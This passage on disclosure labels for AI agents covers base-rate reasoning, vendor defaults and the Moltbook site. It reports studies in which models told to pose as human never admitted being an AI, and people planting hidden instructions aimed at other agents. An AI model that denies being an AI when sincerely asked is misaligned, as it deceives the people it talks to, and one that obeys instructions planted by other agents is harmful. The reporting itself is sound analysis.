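A missing label is much stronger evidence of misuse when the reader already knows that an account is an agent's. In a group of 100 agents, 25 are misused and unlabelled, and 80% of the 75 honest agents are labelled. Of the 40 agents without labels, 62.5% are therefore misused, compared with 25% if no agents were labelled. A missing label is informative in a channel that only agents use, such as those Chan and colleagues propose, but not in an ordinary comment section.

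The last row shows why one might give credentials to people instead. If 90% of people had them, an account with neither a credential nor a label would be about seven times as likely to be misused as under the second row. But 90 of the 130 accounts with neither would belong to people, including many who couldn't get a credential or didn't want one. A site that blocked all 130 would shut out more than three people for every misused agent. And if ten of the misused agents borrowed credentials, they would look more trustworthy than the people without them.

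### Agents that disclose and operators who don't calculate

The model assumes that the operator decides whether to disclose, but sometimes the agent itself discloses, as TomWikiAssist did when a Wikipedia editor contacted it. The agent that complained to Schneier had instructions never to claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked, and it went further by saying in its posts that it was an AI.

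Experiments suggest that models' honesty about being an AI depends heavily on the operator's instructions. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), researchers asked models about their expertise. With no assigned profession, the models mentioned being an AI in at least 99.8% of their answers. They did so in 60.1% of answers when told to act as a financial adviser and in 24.0% when told to act as a neurosurgeon.

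A direct order to pose as a human had a stronger effect. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 such an order, then put five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", to each model 20 times. None of the models ever admitted to being an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that a standing instruction to disclose helped unevenly, and that under adversarial instructions the models still disclosed less than 25% of the time, often never. Newer models may behave better, but an operator who wants to deceive can choose which model to use. Disclosure by the agent itself is therefore most useful where the operator hasn't thought about disclosure.

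Careless operators also don't fit the model, because a penalty they never think about can't deter them. Chan and colleagues describe a user whose shopping and media assistant malfunctions in the background and starts spamming discussion forums. A forum can revoke the agent's access, but the agent will carry on elsewhere. If the agent had an ID, several forums could report the same agent to the company running it, which could shut it down and tell the user. The user has no reason to hide the ID and would probably be grateful for the warning.

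Whether these operators use a label depends on whether the vendor switches it on for them. Few vendors appear to have done so. In the AI Agent Index's latest snapshot, which its *Further Details* dates to 31 December 2025, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default disclosure. Thirteen of the 30 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents, and Staufer and colleagues found that these platforms generally left it to the business to tell people they were dealing with an AI. One vendor, Browser Use, advertised that its agent could browse "like a human".

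The index is based on public documents and correspondence with developers, not on tests, so some agents may disclose more than is documented. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell people, legitimate agents and scrapers apart. This is a fair description of a small site whose operator sees only a user-agent string and an address, but it is too strong as a general claim because Amazon has recognised agents that didn't identify themselves.

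A vendor also has a commercial reason not to label by default. If it labels its agents and its competitors don't, sites may block only its customers, while every site benefits from easier identification. Hu and colleagues see the same problem in safety testing for marketplaces of agent tools, where each company pays for its own tests but everyone shares the benefit. They argue that without a requirement, each company's rational choice is to spend nothing.

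### People posing as agents on Moltbook

People have a reason to fake the agent label where being an agent is an advantage. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 as a place for AI agents. Its agents seemed to found a religion and call for the end of humanity, and screenshots of their posts spread worldwide.

People could easily have written those posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected, and that 404 Media reported the flaw let anyone post as any agent. Wiz also found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. That ratio is weak evidence of who was posting, because only about 185,000 agents were active in the data collected for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026).

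Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. Moltbook agents typically checked the site every four hours or more and decided whether to post, but a person could make an agent post at any time. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with very erratic gaps scores above 1.

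| Score | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Probably autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Probably human-influenced | 54.8% |

The true share of autonomous accounts is probably higher than 15.3%. An agent that woke on schedule but posted only half the time, at random, would score about 0.7 and count as unclear, even though no person had intervened. A high score doesn't prove human influence, since a computer that is often switched off also produces erratic gaps between posts.

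Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which every operator had to reconnect their agent by hand. Accounts with irregular timing were heavily over-represented among the first to return. This shows that their operators were attentive, but not that they wrote the agents' posts. Li found no viral episode that clearly began with an autonomous agent, and traced four of the six he examined to accounts with signs of human involvement.

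The problem continued after the first weeks. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 agents up to 29 March, could not separate autonomous agents from people because Moltbook didn't verify that an account belonged to an agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got around the site's agent verification to post spam and hidden instructions aimed at other agents. Even genuine agents followed files in which operators had set out the agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules, so an accurate "agent" label would not show how much of a post was the operator's idea.
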